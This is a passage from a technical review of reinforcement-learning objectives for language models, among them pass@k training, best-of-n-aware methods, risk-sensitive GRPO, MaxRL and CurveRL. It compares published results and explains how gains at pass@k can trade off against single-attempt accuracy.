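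Chow and colleagues tested this on the MATH benchmark with Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Training with the learned verifier as the selector raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% but did not significantly improve pass@32. Training with the true reward as the selector raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0% but improved best-of-32 accuracy less. Chow and colleagues conclude that it is critical to train with the verifier the system will later use.

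Training with the learned verifier also raised single-attempt accuracy, from 22% to 26%. Choosing the best of 32 answers therefore added about 4.8 points both before and after training. The results for code, where unit tests select the answer, fit the original aim better. Pass@16 on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

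For replies with no right answer, such as summaries, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use a win rate instead. The trained model and the base model each produce a reply by best-of-n, and the win rate is how often the trained model's reply scores higher. The method maximises this win rate minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. They prove that some transformation of the reward makes ordinary training, with the same penalty, reach the optimal policy, so the problem is to find a good transformation. Their method has three steps:

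1. Draw 100 replies to each prompt from the base model, and replace a new reply's reward with the share of those 100 that it beats, u.
2. Transform this share with a steep function, such as e^(10u).
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on the result.

The function rewards improvement most near the top. Moving a reply from u = 0.95 to u = 1 adds more reward than moving one from 0.5 to 0.9. Because the function uses shares, only the order of the reward model's scores matters, not their scale. But every reply that beats all 100 base-model replies gets the maximum, so the method can't distinguish between them.

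In experiments with Google's PaLM-2 models, *InfAlign* improved best-of-n and worst-of-n win rates by 3% to 8% over other training methods. The worst-of-n version prepares a model for an attacker who keeps the most harmful of n replies. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the replies, and it matched human preferences about 77% of the time. Unlike Chow and colleagues' objective, *InfAlign* has no separate true reward during training, so it doesn't correct the selector's mistakes.

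### The opposite aim: distilling best-of-n

Best-of-n distillation sounds similar but trains a model for a user who draws one sample. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a policy so that its single replies resemble the ones that best-of-n would have selected, which saves the cost of drawing n replies each time. If u is again the share of the original policy's replies that a given reply beats, its target probability is

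n · π(y | x) · u^(n−1)

With n = 4, this nearly quadruples the probability of the very best replies and halves that of a median one.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, contrast distillation with best-of-n-aware training. After distillation, the policy's own samples should be good, so the user needs no selector. Best-of-n-aware training keeps the selector and needs only one of the n samples to be good, so the policy can try different approaches with the others. They also point out that one round of distillation can only make a single sample as good as the original policy's best of n, and that improving further takes repeated rounds.

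Training for the best single reply and training for the best of several call for different rewards. Ordinary training with log u as the reward amounts to distillation and is close to optimal for the win rate of a single reply. When *InfAlign* compared rewards for best-of-4, log u gave a lower win rate than e^(10u) at the same amount of drift from the base model.

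## Setting how strongly rare successes are favoured

Max@k ties the strength of risk-seeking to a whole number k. This is awkward when users will draw many more samples than training can afford, as *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) notes is often the case. The exponential objective has no k. It sets the strength with a positive number β, which can take any value:

J = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

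Here E is the average over the policy's samples for one prompt. Training then averages J over the prompts.

### From the average to the maximum

For small β, a series expansion gives

J ≈ mean reward + (β/2) × variance of the reward

so J treats variation among the rewards as a bonus. For large β, the highest rewards dominate the average and J approaches the maximum. If the policy reaches that maximum with probability q, J falls short of it by about log(1/q)/β, so a rare success counts at close to full value only when β is large.

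The earlier safe policy A has J = 0.6 at every β. Policy B, the gamble that pays off a tenth of the time, has J = 0.25 at β = 2 and J = 0.77 at β = 10, and it overtakes A at about β = 5.7. These values depend on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplied every reward by ten, β = 2 would favour high scores as strongly as β = 20 did before.

The policy gradient gives sample i the weight

(1/β) × [exp(βrᵢ) / (average of exp(βr) over the batch) − 1]

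For the four programs that passed 20%, 40%, 50% and 90% of their tests, the weights are:

| Reward | β near 0 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.12 |

With β near 0, each weight is the reward minus the average, as in ordinary training. At β = 8, the three weaker programs have almost the same weight, so the update treats a mediocre program almost the same as a bad one. Raising β further shrinks all the weights.

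### Risk-sensitive GRPO

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replaced GRPO's usual advantages with these weights. They first tried the objective on a toy problem with 100 options, where the policy started concentrated on an option that scores 0.6 and the best option scores 1. The policy found the best option only when β was at least 4, and otherwise stayed at 0.6.

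A smaller example shows how ordinary training gets stuck. Suppose three options score 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy picks them with probabilities 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. The average reward is 0.48, so the 0.6 option scores above average and gains probability, partly from the best option. One gradient step of size 1 lowers the best option's probability from 1.00% to 0.95%. With β = 8, the 0.6 option gets a slightly negative weight, and the same step raises the best option's probability to 1.04%. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always raises the best option's probability, but that beyond some point a larger β raises it more slowly.

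This argument needs an option with an intermediate reward, which a right-or-wrong verifier never gives. Their experiments with language models all used maths problems with right-or-wrong answers, so the gains there must have another source. With such rewards the objective depends only on the success probability p, and β changes how much each prompt counts. Leaving out the constant factor 1/β, the prompt weight is

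(e^β − 1) / (1 + p(e^β − 1))

At β = 2, this weight falls from 6.4 for prompts the model almost never solves to 0.86 for those it always solves. Unlike the weight in pass@k training, it never gets close to zero.

The table shows average scores in percent on six maths benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Math models. Two of the earlier pass@k methods are included for comparison:

| Method | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@32 | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@32 |
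|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.7 | 30.5 | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Chen, Qin and colleagues | 20.9 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| Risk-sensitive GRPO | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |

Risk-sensitive GRPO improved pass@32 over GRPO for both models without a real loss in pass@1. On the 7B model, it had the best pass@1 but a lower pass@32 than the two pass@k methods, as expected from an objective that keeps some weight on easy prompts. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

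Jiang and colleagues compared β = 0, 2, 4 and 8. With a larger β, the model solved more of the training problems at least once during the run, but its average reward rose more slowly. They recommend β = 2 as the best compromise. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the method did not prevent the trained model from falling below its base model at large k.

### Training on a single problem

In scientific search there may be only one prompt, and the developer needs one very good answer to it. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the problem they wanted it to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps with 512 attempts per step, which costs about $500 per problem. It returns the best solution found during the run, after which the trained model is no longer needed.

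The objective is log E[exp(βR)], with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one β for every task. A large β made training unstable early on, while a small one left almost no signal later, when the attempts differed only slightly. They therefore choose β separately for each group of 64 attempts. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), which reuses the rule, spells it out. Let qᵢ be attempt i's share of the total exponential weight and K the number of attempts in the group. The program searches for the β at which

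Σ qᵢ log(K qᵢ) = log 2

The left side measures how far the shares are from equal. When it equals log 2, the shares are as concentrated as if half of the attempts had equal shares and the rest had none.

For the four programs above, the rule gives β ≈ 5, and the best program has 80% of the total exponential weight. If the scores later in training are 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.89, the differences are a tenth as large, so the rule gives β ≈ 50 and the same shares. With β fixed at 2, the best program's weight in the update (its exponential weight divided by the group's average, minus 1) would be only 0.08, compared with 2.2 under the rule. The drawback is that the rule magnifies small differences whether they come from better solutions or from noisy measurements. If half or more of the attempts tie for the best score, the rule also has no exact solution, and *Evolving in Thought Space* uses the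 largest β it allows.

TTT-Discover also stores its solutions and starts new attempts from the good ones. To choose a starting solution s, it adapts PUCT, a rule from tree search, and picks the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward of any solution generated directly from s, or the reward of s itself if the program hasn't built on s yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. n(s) is the number of times the program has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c sets the amount of exploration. Earlier versions of the rule used the average result for Q. Using the best result favours a starting point that once led to an excellent solution, even if most attempts from it failed.

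| Task | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | none | 1,161 |
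| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder programming contest 58 (higher is better) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |

TTT-Discover set records at the time on all of these tasks except the second inequality. On a second chip-programming task, it did not significantly beat the best human entry. With a smaller model, it matched the best known ways of packing 26 and 32 circles into a square.

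Some of this success came from the number of attempts. Simply drawing 25,600 independent attempts from the untrained model gave 0.380906 on the Erdős problem, which also beat the previous record. On TriMul, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the objective and the reuse of solutions separately:

| Training objective | Reuses solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adapted β | yes | 1,203 |
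| Exponential, β = 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adapted β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training | no | 5,352 |

Reuse made the largest difference, since neither objective was much better than no training without it. With reuse, training on the average reward helped only slightly, while the adapted exponential objective cut the runtime by about 40%. This is good evidence for the objective, though from a single task. The comparison with β = 2 is weaker evidence because the effect of a fixed β depends on the reward scale, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could improve the alternatives. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) has since applied the same objective and rule to the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

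### Directing the search by uncertainty

The exponential objective doesn't keep the search varied. Riaz and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on four of these maths problems and sorted the valid attempts by type of algorithm. By the end of training, a single type made up 82% to 93% of them. Riaz and colleagues attribute this kind of collapse to training on expected reward, but TTT-Discover trains on the exponential objective.

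Their remedy adds a bonus for attempts about which the model is uncertain. They train five small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on top of one frozen model, and measure how much the adapters disagree about each next token:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the five predictions

The subtraction separates two kinds of uncertainty. If every adapter gives two tokens equal probability, the disagreement is zero, because they all predict that either token could follow. If some adapters give nearly all the probability to one token and the rest give it to the other, the disagreement is high, which suggests that the model has not yet learned what works there. Each attempt's bonus depends on its average disagreement over the 7% of tokens where disagreement is highest. The bonus grows with β, so it becomes stronger as the scores bunch together. Another term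 in the objective keeps the adapters from becoming identical.

The best score improved on three of the four problems and fell slightly on the Erdős problem. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the bound improved from 1.567 to 1.561. TTT-Discover reached a much lower 1.505 with the same model, but it used 25,600 attempts per run, while Riaz and colleagues used 384. On the 26-circle packing problem, 384 attempts reached essentially the best known value. Without the term that keeps the adapters apart, their disagreement vanished within two rounds and the packing was no better than the baseline's. The method clearly kept more types of algorithm in use, but with one run per problem, the small gains in the best score could be luck.

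### Maximum likelihood

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *CurveRL* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient of log E[exp(βR)] approaches the gradient of log p as β grows, because the prompt weight becomes 1/p. The maximum reward would not be a useful training objective here, since it is 1 for any prompt the model can solve at all.

Maximising log p is maximum likelihood, the standard way to train an image classifier. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to RLVR under the name MaxRL. The logarithm has the expansion

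log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the gradient is a mixture of the pass@k gradients for every k:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Mean-reward training keeps only the first term.

The estimate from a batch is simple. Ordinary training without a baseline adds up ∇log π over the correct samples and divides by the number of samples drawn, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of correct samples. With N samples this gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms of the mixture, and the prompt weight is

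(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline, which drops the last of the N terms. A sample's advantage is then its reward minus the group average, divided by that average. If one of eight samples is correct, its advantage is 7 and each of the others gets −1. If four are correct, each correct sample gets 1 and each incorrect one gets −1. A group with no correct samples still gives no training signal.

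The paper also tests log E[R] for graded rewards. In a maze task that rewards short routes, this gave a higher average score and a higher best-of-32 score than GRPO. But log E[R] changes only how much each prompt counts. On any one prompt, it still ranks policies by their average reward, so it would rank A above B.

### What the prompt weights imply

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
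| Mean reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| Top eighth of samples | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| log E[exp(2R)] | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood, log p | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because changing the learning rate can rescale a whole row. Likelihood gives a prompt at p = 0.01 ten times the weight of one at p = 0.1, while pass@8 gives it twice the weight. Pass@8 differs from mean reward mostly in giving little weight to prompts that the model solves half the time. The exponential objective with β = 2 favours rare successes the least of the four alternatives to mean reward.

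Reaching the weight of 100 would require an unlimited number of samples. With eight samples, the MaxRL estimate without a baseline has expected weights of 7.7, 5.7 and 2.0. Its weight on the hardest prompts is nearly the same as that of pass@8, so with few samples the choice between them mainly affects the easier prompts.

The earlier policy that mixes strategy A, which solves 80% of the prompts, with strategy B, which solves the rest, shows where each objective would lead:

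| Objective | Best share of A | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| log E[exp(2R)] | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Likelihood | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Pass@8 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.997 |

Training on the top eighth scores all shares from 0.125 to 0.875 equally, because both kinds of prompt are then above its cutoff. In this example, a developer whose users always draw eight samples and check them should train on pass@8. If some users draw only one sample, training on likelihood instead would raise pass@1 by 15 points and lower pass@8 by three.

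### Why the target need not be the training objective

In the example, pass@8 training has the highest pass@8 by definition, because the table shows the optimum of each objective. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and the developer tests the model on new prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares MaxRL with Walder and Karkhanis's method for k = 16, using 128 samples per prompt. A tiny model learned to solve mazes, and a 360-million-parameter language model trained on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. The scores are in percent:

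| Training | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 29.3 | 40.1 |
| Pass@16 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 30.7 | 53.6 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 33.2 | 60.3 |

MaxRL did better at pass@16 than the method that was maximising pass@16. It also did better at pass@1 than training on the average reward, which directly targets pass@1 and reached only 27.5% on GSM8K. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base, MaxRL matched or beat pass@k training for k = 4, 8 and 16 on four maths benchmarks.

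The paper's tentative explanation is that MaxRL makes better use of the samples by combining the signals for many values of k. The weights make this plausible. At p = 0.5, the pass@16 weight is below 0.001, so training nearly stops on a prompt that the model still fails half the time. With 128 samples, MaxRL gives that prompt a weight of 2. At p = 0.001, its weight is about 119, compared with 16 for pass@16. A metric's gradient measures how much a small change to the model would improve the metric now, not how learning from one prompt might later help with another.

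Developers already judge image classifiers by accuracy but train them on the logarithm of the correct label's probability. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, a classifier was trained from scratch with a reward of 1 for each correct label. Mean-reward training made little progress because correct guesses were rare at first. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

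On GSM8K, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30, so a developer with a small training budget might see no benefit from MaxRL. The comparison also kept the other settings the same for both methods instead of tuning them for pass@16 training, which may have put pass@16 training at a disadvantage.

The paper's evidence that MaxRL adds new abilities is weaker. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the base model and the GRPO model both solved 23, and the MaxRL model solved 27. But on the three problems that only MaxRL solved, it was right in 15 of 12,288 attempts. Random guessing among the thousand possible AIME answers would have been right about 12 times.

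### Weights that change during training

Sun and colleagues argue that no prompt weight is best for every purpose, because the choice depends on how much the developer values rare successes. Maximum likelihood has optimal properties in statistics, but the proofs assume that the data come from a fixed population, and a policy changes its own data as it trains.

Their method, CurveRL, sets the weights according to how the model is currently doing on other prompts. It records the success rates from the last ten training steps, leaving out prompts with no successes or no failures, and gives a prompt with success rate p the weight

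f(p) / F(p)

where f(p) is the share of recent prompts at about that rate and F(p) is the share at that rate or below. With eight samples per prompt, the possible rates run from 1/8 to 7/8. If recent prompts are spread evenly over these seven rates, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/7, the same proportions as in maximum likelihood. If 35% of the prompts are at 7/8 late in training, the weight there is 0.35 instead of 0.14, so training puts more effort into the rate where many prompts now are.

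Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models and averaged the results over five maths benchmarks. For the 4B model, pass@64 was 43.7% with GRPO, 48.7% with MaxRL and 53.4% with CurveRL, and pass@1 was 25.1%, 26.4% and 26.7% respectively. For the 1.7B model, CurveRL led MaxRL by only 2.2 points at pass@64. Recording success rates over a window of one or fifty steps instead of ten lowered the 1.7B model's pass@64 by about two points on a similar set of benchmarks, so CurveRL's small lead may depend on choosing a good window.

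## Protecting accuracy on a single attempt

Objectives that favour hard prompts can lower a model's accuracy on a single attempt, which some users will still depend on. Walder and Karkhanis measured this cost on code. They trained two models on the MBPP problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward, and tested them on HumanEval. Scores are in percent:

| Training k | Gemma 2, pass@1 | Gemma 2, pass@16 | Llama 3.1, pass@1 | Llama 3.1, pass@16 |
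|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 75.9 |
| 4 | 36.5 | 69.5 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 8 | 35.8 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 79.3 |

Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 by 10.9 points for Gemma and 6.5 for Llama, but lowered pass@1 by 2.0 and 3.8 points respectively. The maths models, whose answers could only be right or wrong, also lost some pass@1.

Training for pass@k can lower pass@1, which is puzzling when answers are either right or wrong, because the two gradients point the same way on any one prompt. Barakat and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between prompts. All prompts share the same model parameters, so an update that helps on some can hurt on others.

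### Prompt interference

Let ∇p(x) be the direction in which a change to the parameters raises the success probability on prompt x fastest. For two prompts x and x′, Barakat and colleagues define

κ(x, x′) = ∇p(x) · ∇p(x′)

A small step of size η along ∇p(x) changes the success probability on x′ by about η times κ. If κ is negative, the two prompts interfere negatively, meaning that a step that raises the success probability on one lowers it on the other. Because κ is symmetric, if learning an easy prompt harms a hard one, learning the hard one also harms the easy one.

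Their smallest example has two prompts that look almost identical to the model but have opposite correct answers. The model solves the easy one with probability 0.86 and the hard one with probability 0.10. At k = 10, the hard prompt has a weight of 3.88 and the easy one a weight of about 0.0000002, so nearly the whole update comes from the hard prompt. One large step raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

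Similar wording is a poor guide to which prompts interfere with each other. Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem together with one easy problem. An easy problem on an unrelated subject slowed progress on the hard one substantially, while a closely related problem of the same difficulty slowed it less, if at all.

### When the two gradients oppose each other

Write J₁ for average pass@1 and J_k for average pass@k. The agreement score of a prompt measures whether improving it also improves the average:

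a(x) = ∇p(x) · ∇J₁

A prompt with a negative score pulls against the rest. With w(x) as the prompt weight under pass@k, Barakat and colleagues show that

∇J_k · ∇J₁ = average of w(x)a(x) = (average weight) × |∇J₁|² + cov(w, a)

If this number is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. The first term on the right can't be negative, so the gradients conflict only if the covariance is strongly negative, meaning that the prompts with the largest weights tend to have the lowest agreement. Hard prompts alone do not cause a conflict, because the two gradients never oppose each other for any k if no prompt has negative agreement.

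For example, when the policy that mixes strategies A and B uses A 80% of the time, the agreement score is +0.6 on A's prompts, which are 80% of the total, and −0.6 on B's. The average score is +0.36 with equal weights but −0.20 with the pass@8 weights, so a small step of pass@8 training lowers pass@1 in this case.

Barakat and colleagues also prove that if the interfering prompts are all harder than the others, the gradients must oppose each other once k passes a threshold. For this policy the conflict starts at k = 3. If the policy used A only 60% of the time, it would start at k = 5. In real data the two groups' success probabilities may overlap, in which case no threshold is guaranteed.

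### Gradients in two reasoning models

Barakat and colleagues measured agreement scores in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two models that learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. They drew 32 answers to each of 2,000 maths problems and kept only the problems at the extremes of difficulty:

| | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 86 | 29 |
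| Easy problems | 464 | 627 |
| Average agreement, equal weights | +0.0028 | +0.030 |
| Average agreement, pass@k weights | −0.0011 | −0.27 |

The positive averages are uninformative because the equally weighted average is the squared length of ∇J₁, which can't be negative. The negative averages support the theory because they mean that the gradients from hard problems opposed the average gradient. The sign stayed negative for the Llama model when Barakat and colleagues moved the cutoffs for "easy" and "hard".

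They call the experiment a stress test, and its design does make a conflict more likely. It leaves out problems of medium difficulty, so the easy ones dominate the pass@1 gradient. The gradients cover only the model's final layer. The scores of the hard problems are also based on very few correct answers. Judging by their weights, 38 of Llama's 86 hard problems had exactly one correct answer out of 32.

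Their results on code need similar caution. In one small model, 5.6% of HumanEval problem pairs interfered negatively, and in another model, 23.3% of pairs from a set of 60 MBPP problems did. But the strongest interference on HumanEval was between two problems that the model solved in every sample. A success probability of 1 can't rise, so the true gradients for these problems are close to zero and the measured interference is probably noise.

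*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports little gradient interference. This finding and that of Barakat and colleagues can both be true, because the paper compares correct samples with wrong ones, while Barakat and colleagues compare the success gradients of different prompts.

### Five pass@8 training runs

The better test is a set of complete training runs. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 five times, each time on 2,000 randomly chosen problems, and updated only a small set of added parameters. At five points in each run they drew 32 answers to each of 500 held-out problems. The cosine in the last column is 1 when the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite:

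| Step | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Over the whole run, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a margin of about half a point. Pass@1 also fell faster as the conflict grew, by 0.3 points in the first 125 steps and 0.8 in the last 125. The experiment had no matching run trained on pass@1, so some of the decline could come from the data or the training settings. It also covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of k.

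The final model gives more correct answers than the original only if at least 59% of requests get eight attempts and a way to pick out a correct one. For the model from step 250, the threshold is only 42%, because it already had about three quarters of the eventual gain in pass@8 but little more than a third of the loss in pass@1.

Pass@8 training also does little to stop a model from getting worse at easy prompts. If the success probability on a prompt falls from 0.95 to 0.6, single-attempt accuracy drops by 35 points, while pass@8 drops by less than a tenth of a point. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of forgetting in a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then continued with GRPO mainly on the rare ones. Pass@k rose at first, but the model got steadily worse at the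 common digits, and eventually pass@k fell too. Training meant to raise pass@k can therefore end up lowering it if easy examples are neglected for long enough.

### How much a policy gives up

In the two-strategy example, let w be the share of A. Pass@8 is highest when shifting a little more probability to A would gain as much on A's prompts as it loses on B's:

0.8(1 − w)⁷ = 0.2w⁷

This gives w ≈ 0.55. The table shows the best policy for several values of k:

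| Training k | Share of A | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.997 |

The pass@8 policy scores 27 points lower on pass@1 than using A alone. Going from k = 4 to k = 8 lowers pass@1 by almost four points and raises pass@8 by only about 0.1 points. With real models, the tradeoff from choosing k = 4 instead may be less favorable. In Walder and Karkhanis's code results, k = 4 produced about three quarters of the improvement in pass@16 that k = 8 did, but also 62% to 82% of the loss in pass@1.

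The effect on pass@1 also depends on the starting policy. Training on pass@8 raises pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.53 if the policy starts as an even mix of A and B, but lowers it from 0.79 to 0.53 if it starts as a 99/1 mix, which ordinary training may have produced. This may be why the experiments gave different results. The model in Barakat and colleagues' runs already solved 70% of the test problems in one attempt. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where pass@k training raised pass@1, the ordinarily trained models had almost no single-attempt accuracy to lose.

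### Pass@k first, pass@1 afterwards

One way to protect pass@1 is to change the objective during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and with k = 1 after that. The final model had higher pass@k at every k above 1 than a model trained with k = 1 throughout, and its pass@1 was no lower. They tested only this simple schedule, so their results don't show when it is best to switch.

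Chen and colleagues, the team that adapted GRPO to pass@k, tried the same order on more models. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k, in percent:

| Model and task | Pass@1 training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, maths | 21.2 / 48.7 | 20.9 / 52.9 | 24.2 / 52.2 |
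| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, maths | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 | 3.3 / 13.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, questions with images | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

In these results, pass@k training alone never lowered pass@1 by more than 0.7 points, and the second stage raised pass@1 in every row. In maths, the second stage lowered pass@k somewhat, but pass@k stayed higher than with ordinary training. Repeating both stages took the 1.5B model to 25.7% and 54.7%.

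Much of the largest gain, for the 7B model on puzzles, came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9% in the second stage. On sequential puzzles, it fell from 14.1% to 10.6%. The second stage also adds training time, so a fair comparison needs an ordinary run of the same total length. Chen and colleagues saw pass@1 level off late in ordinary training, so extra time is less likely to explain the whole gain.

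The two-strategy example can't explain why this order works, because in that example a long enough second stage would return the policy to using only A and pass@8 to 0.80. The lasting benefit presumably comes from something the example leaves out, such as learning which prompts need B. It could also come from ending the second stage before the policy narrows again.

### Choosing k and mixing objectives

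The natural choice for k is the number of samples that users will draw, but if some users get only one answer, it is better to treat that number as an upper limit. Barakat and colleagues also advise caution with larger values of k, since these put more weight on prompts that may interfere.

A developer who knows the share s of requests that will get eight attempts and a checker can put it into the objective:

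J = s · pass@8 + (1 − s) · pass@1

With s = 0.5, the best two-strategy policy uses A 87% of the time. It has a pass@1 of 0.72 and a pass@8 of 0.93, so it answers 83% of all requests correctly. A policy that always uses A would answer 80% correctly, and the pass@8 policy would answer 76%.

Researchers have tested slightly different mixtures, with encouraging results. MaxRL, the mixture of pass@k objectives in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, beat GRPO even at pass@1. Chen and colleagues chose the objective separately for each prompt. They ranked prompts by the entropy of the model's answers, then used pass@1 advantages for the higher-entropy half and pass@k advantages for the other half. On their puzzles, this beat using either objective alone, at both pass@1 and pass@k.

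Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the prompt weights but have not tested this. A cap would not be enough in the two-strategy example. At an 80/20 mix, capping the weight of B's prompts at 1 still leaves it about ten thousand times the weight of A's, so the update favours B. Adding some of the pass@1 gradient works because it raises the weight of the easy prompts. Pass@8 plus λ times pass@1 changes at a rate of −0.34 + 0.6λ as probability moves to A, so any λ above 0.56 keeps pass@1 from falling at that point.

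*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps pass@1, which it calls "the deployment metric", as the objective, so there is no k to choose. It changes the update so that rare correct samples keep more of their gradient than redundant ones.

### Watching for a conflict during training

The basic safeguard is to measure pass@1 and pass@k on the same held-out prompts at regular checkpoints, and to decide beforehand how large a drop in pass@1 is acceptable. With a limit of one point, Barakat and colleagues' runs would have stopped at about step 250. The developer should also look at easy and hard prompts separately, because averages can hide the cause of a drop.

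*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends tracking the full distribution of pass@1 across prompts, which requires no gradients. Fairly even improvement across prompts suggests that interference is under control. In the paper's runs on easy problems with eight samples per problem, most problems ended up near 1 while a group stayed stuck near 0. With 128 samples per problem, the distribution stayed more even. Under pass@k training, a developer would also watch for easy prompts whose high pass@1 starts to fall.

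Checking the agreement scores of the hardest prompts is more direct but takes more work. The developer should compute a prompt's gradient and the average gradient from separate sets of answers, because shared sampling noise makes the agreement look higher than it is. Prompts with only one or two successes need more samples before their scores are reliable. Barakat and colleagues used these measurements to diagnose a conflict. They propose giving less weight to the interfering prompts but have not tested whether this protects pass@1.

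Their other untested proposal is a gradient guard. When the pass@k gradient g_k opposes the pass@1 gradient g₁, one such guard removes the part that does so:

g_k − (g_k · g₁ / |g₁|²) g₁

The remaining update leaves pass@1 unchanged to a first approximation. At the cosine of −0.25 that Barakat and colleagues measured at the end of training, it would keep 97% of the gradient's length, so protecting pass@1 might reduce the gain in pass@8 very little. In practice, both gradients are noisy estimates, so the guard would remove partly the wrong component. The guard also works only if some direction helps the hard prompts without harming the others. The two-strategy policy has only one number to adjust and so no such direction, which means the guard would stop its training.

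## Guarding against errors in the reward

Training for pass@k or max@k relies on high rewards going to good answers, but verifiers make mistakes. The model learns mainly from the top-scoring samples, whose scores are the most likely to be too high.

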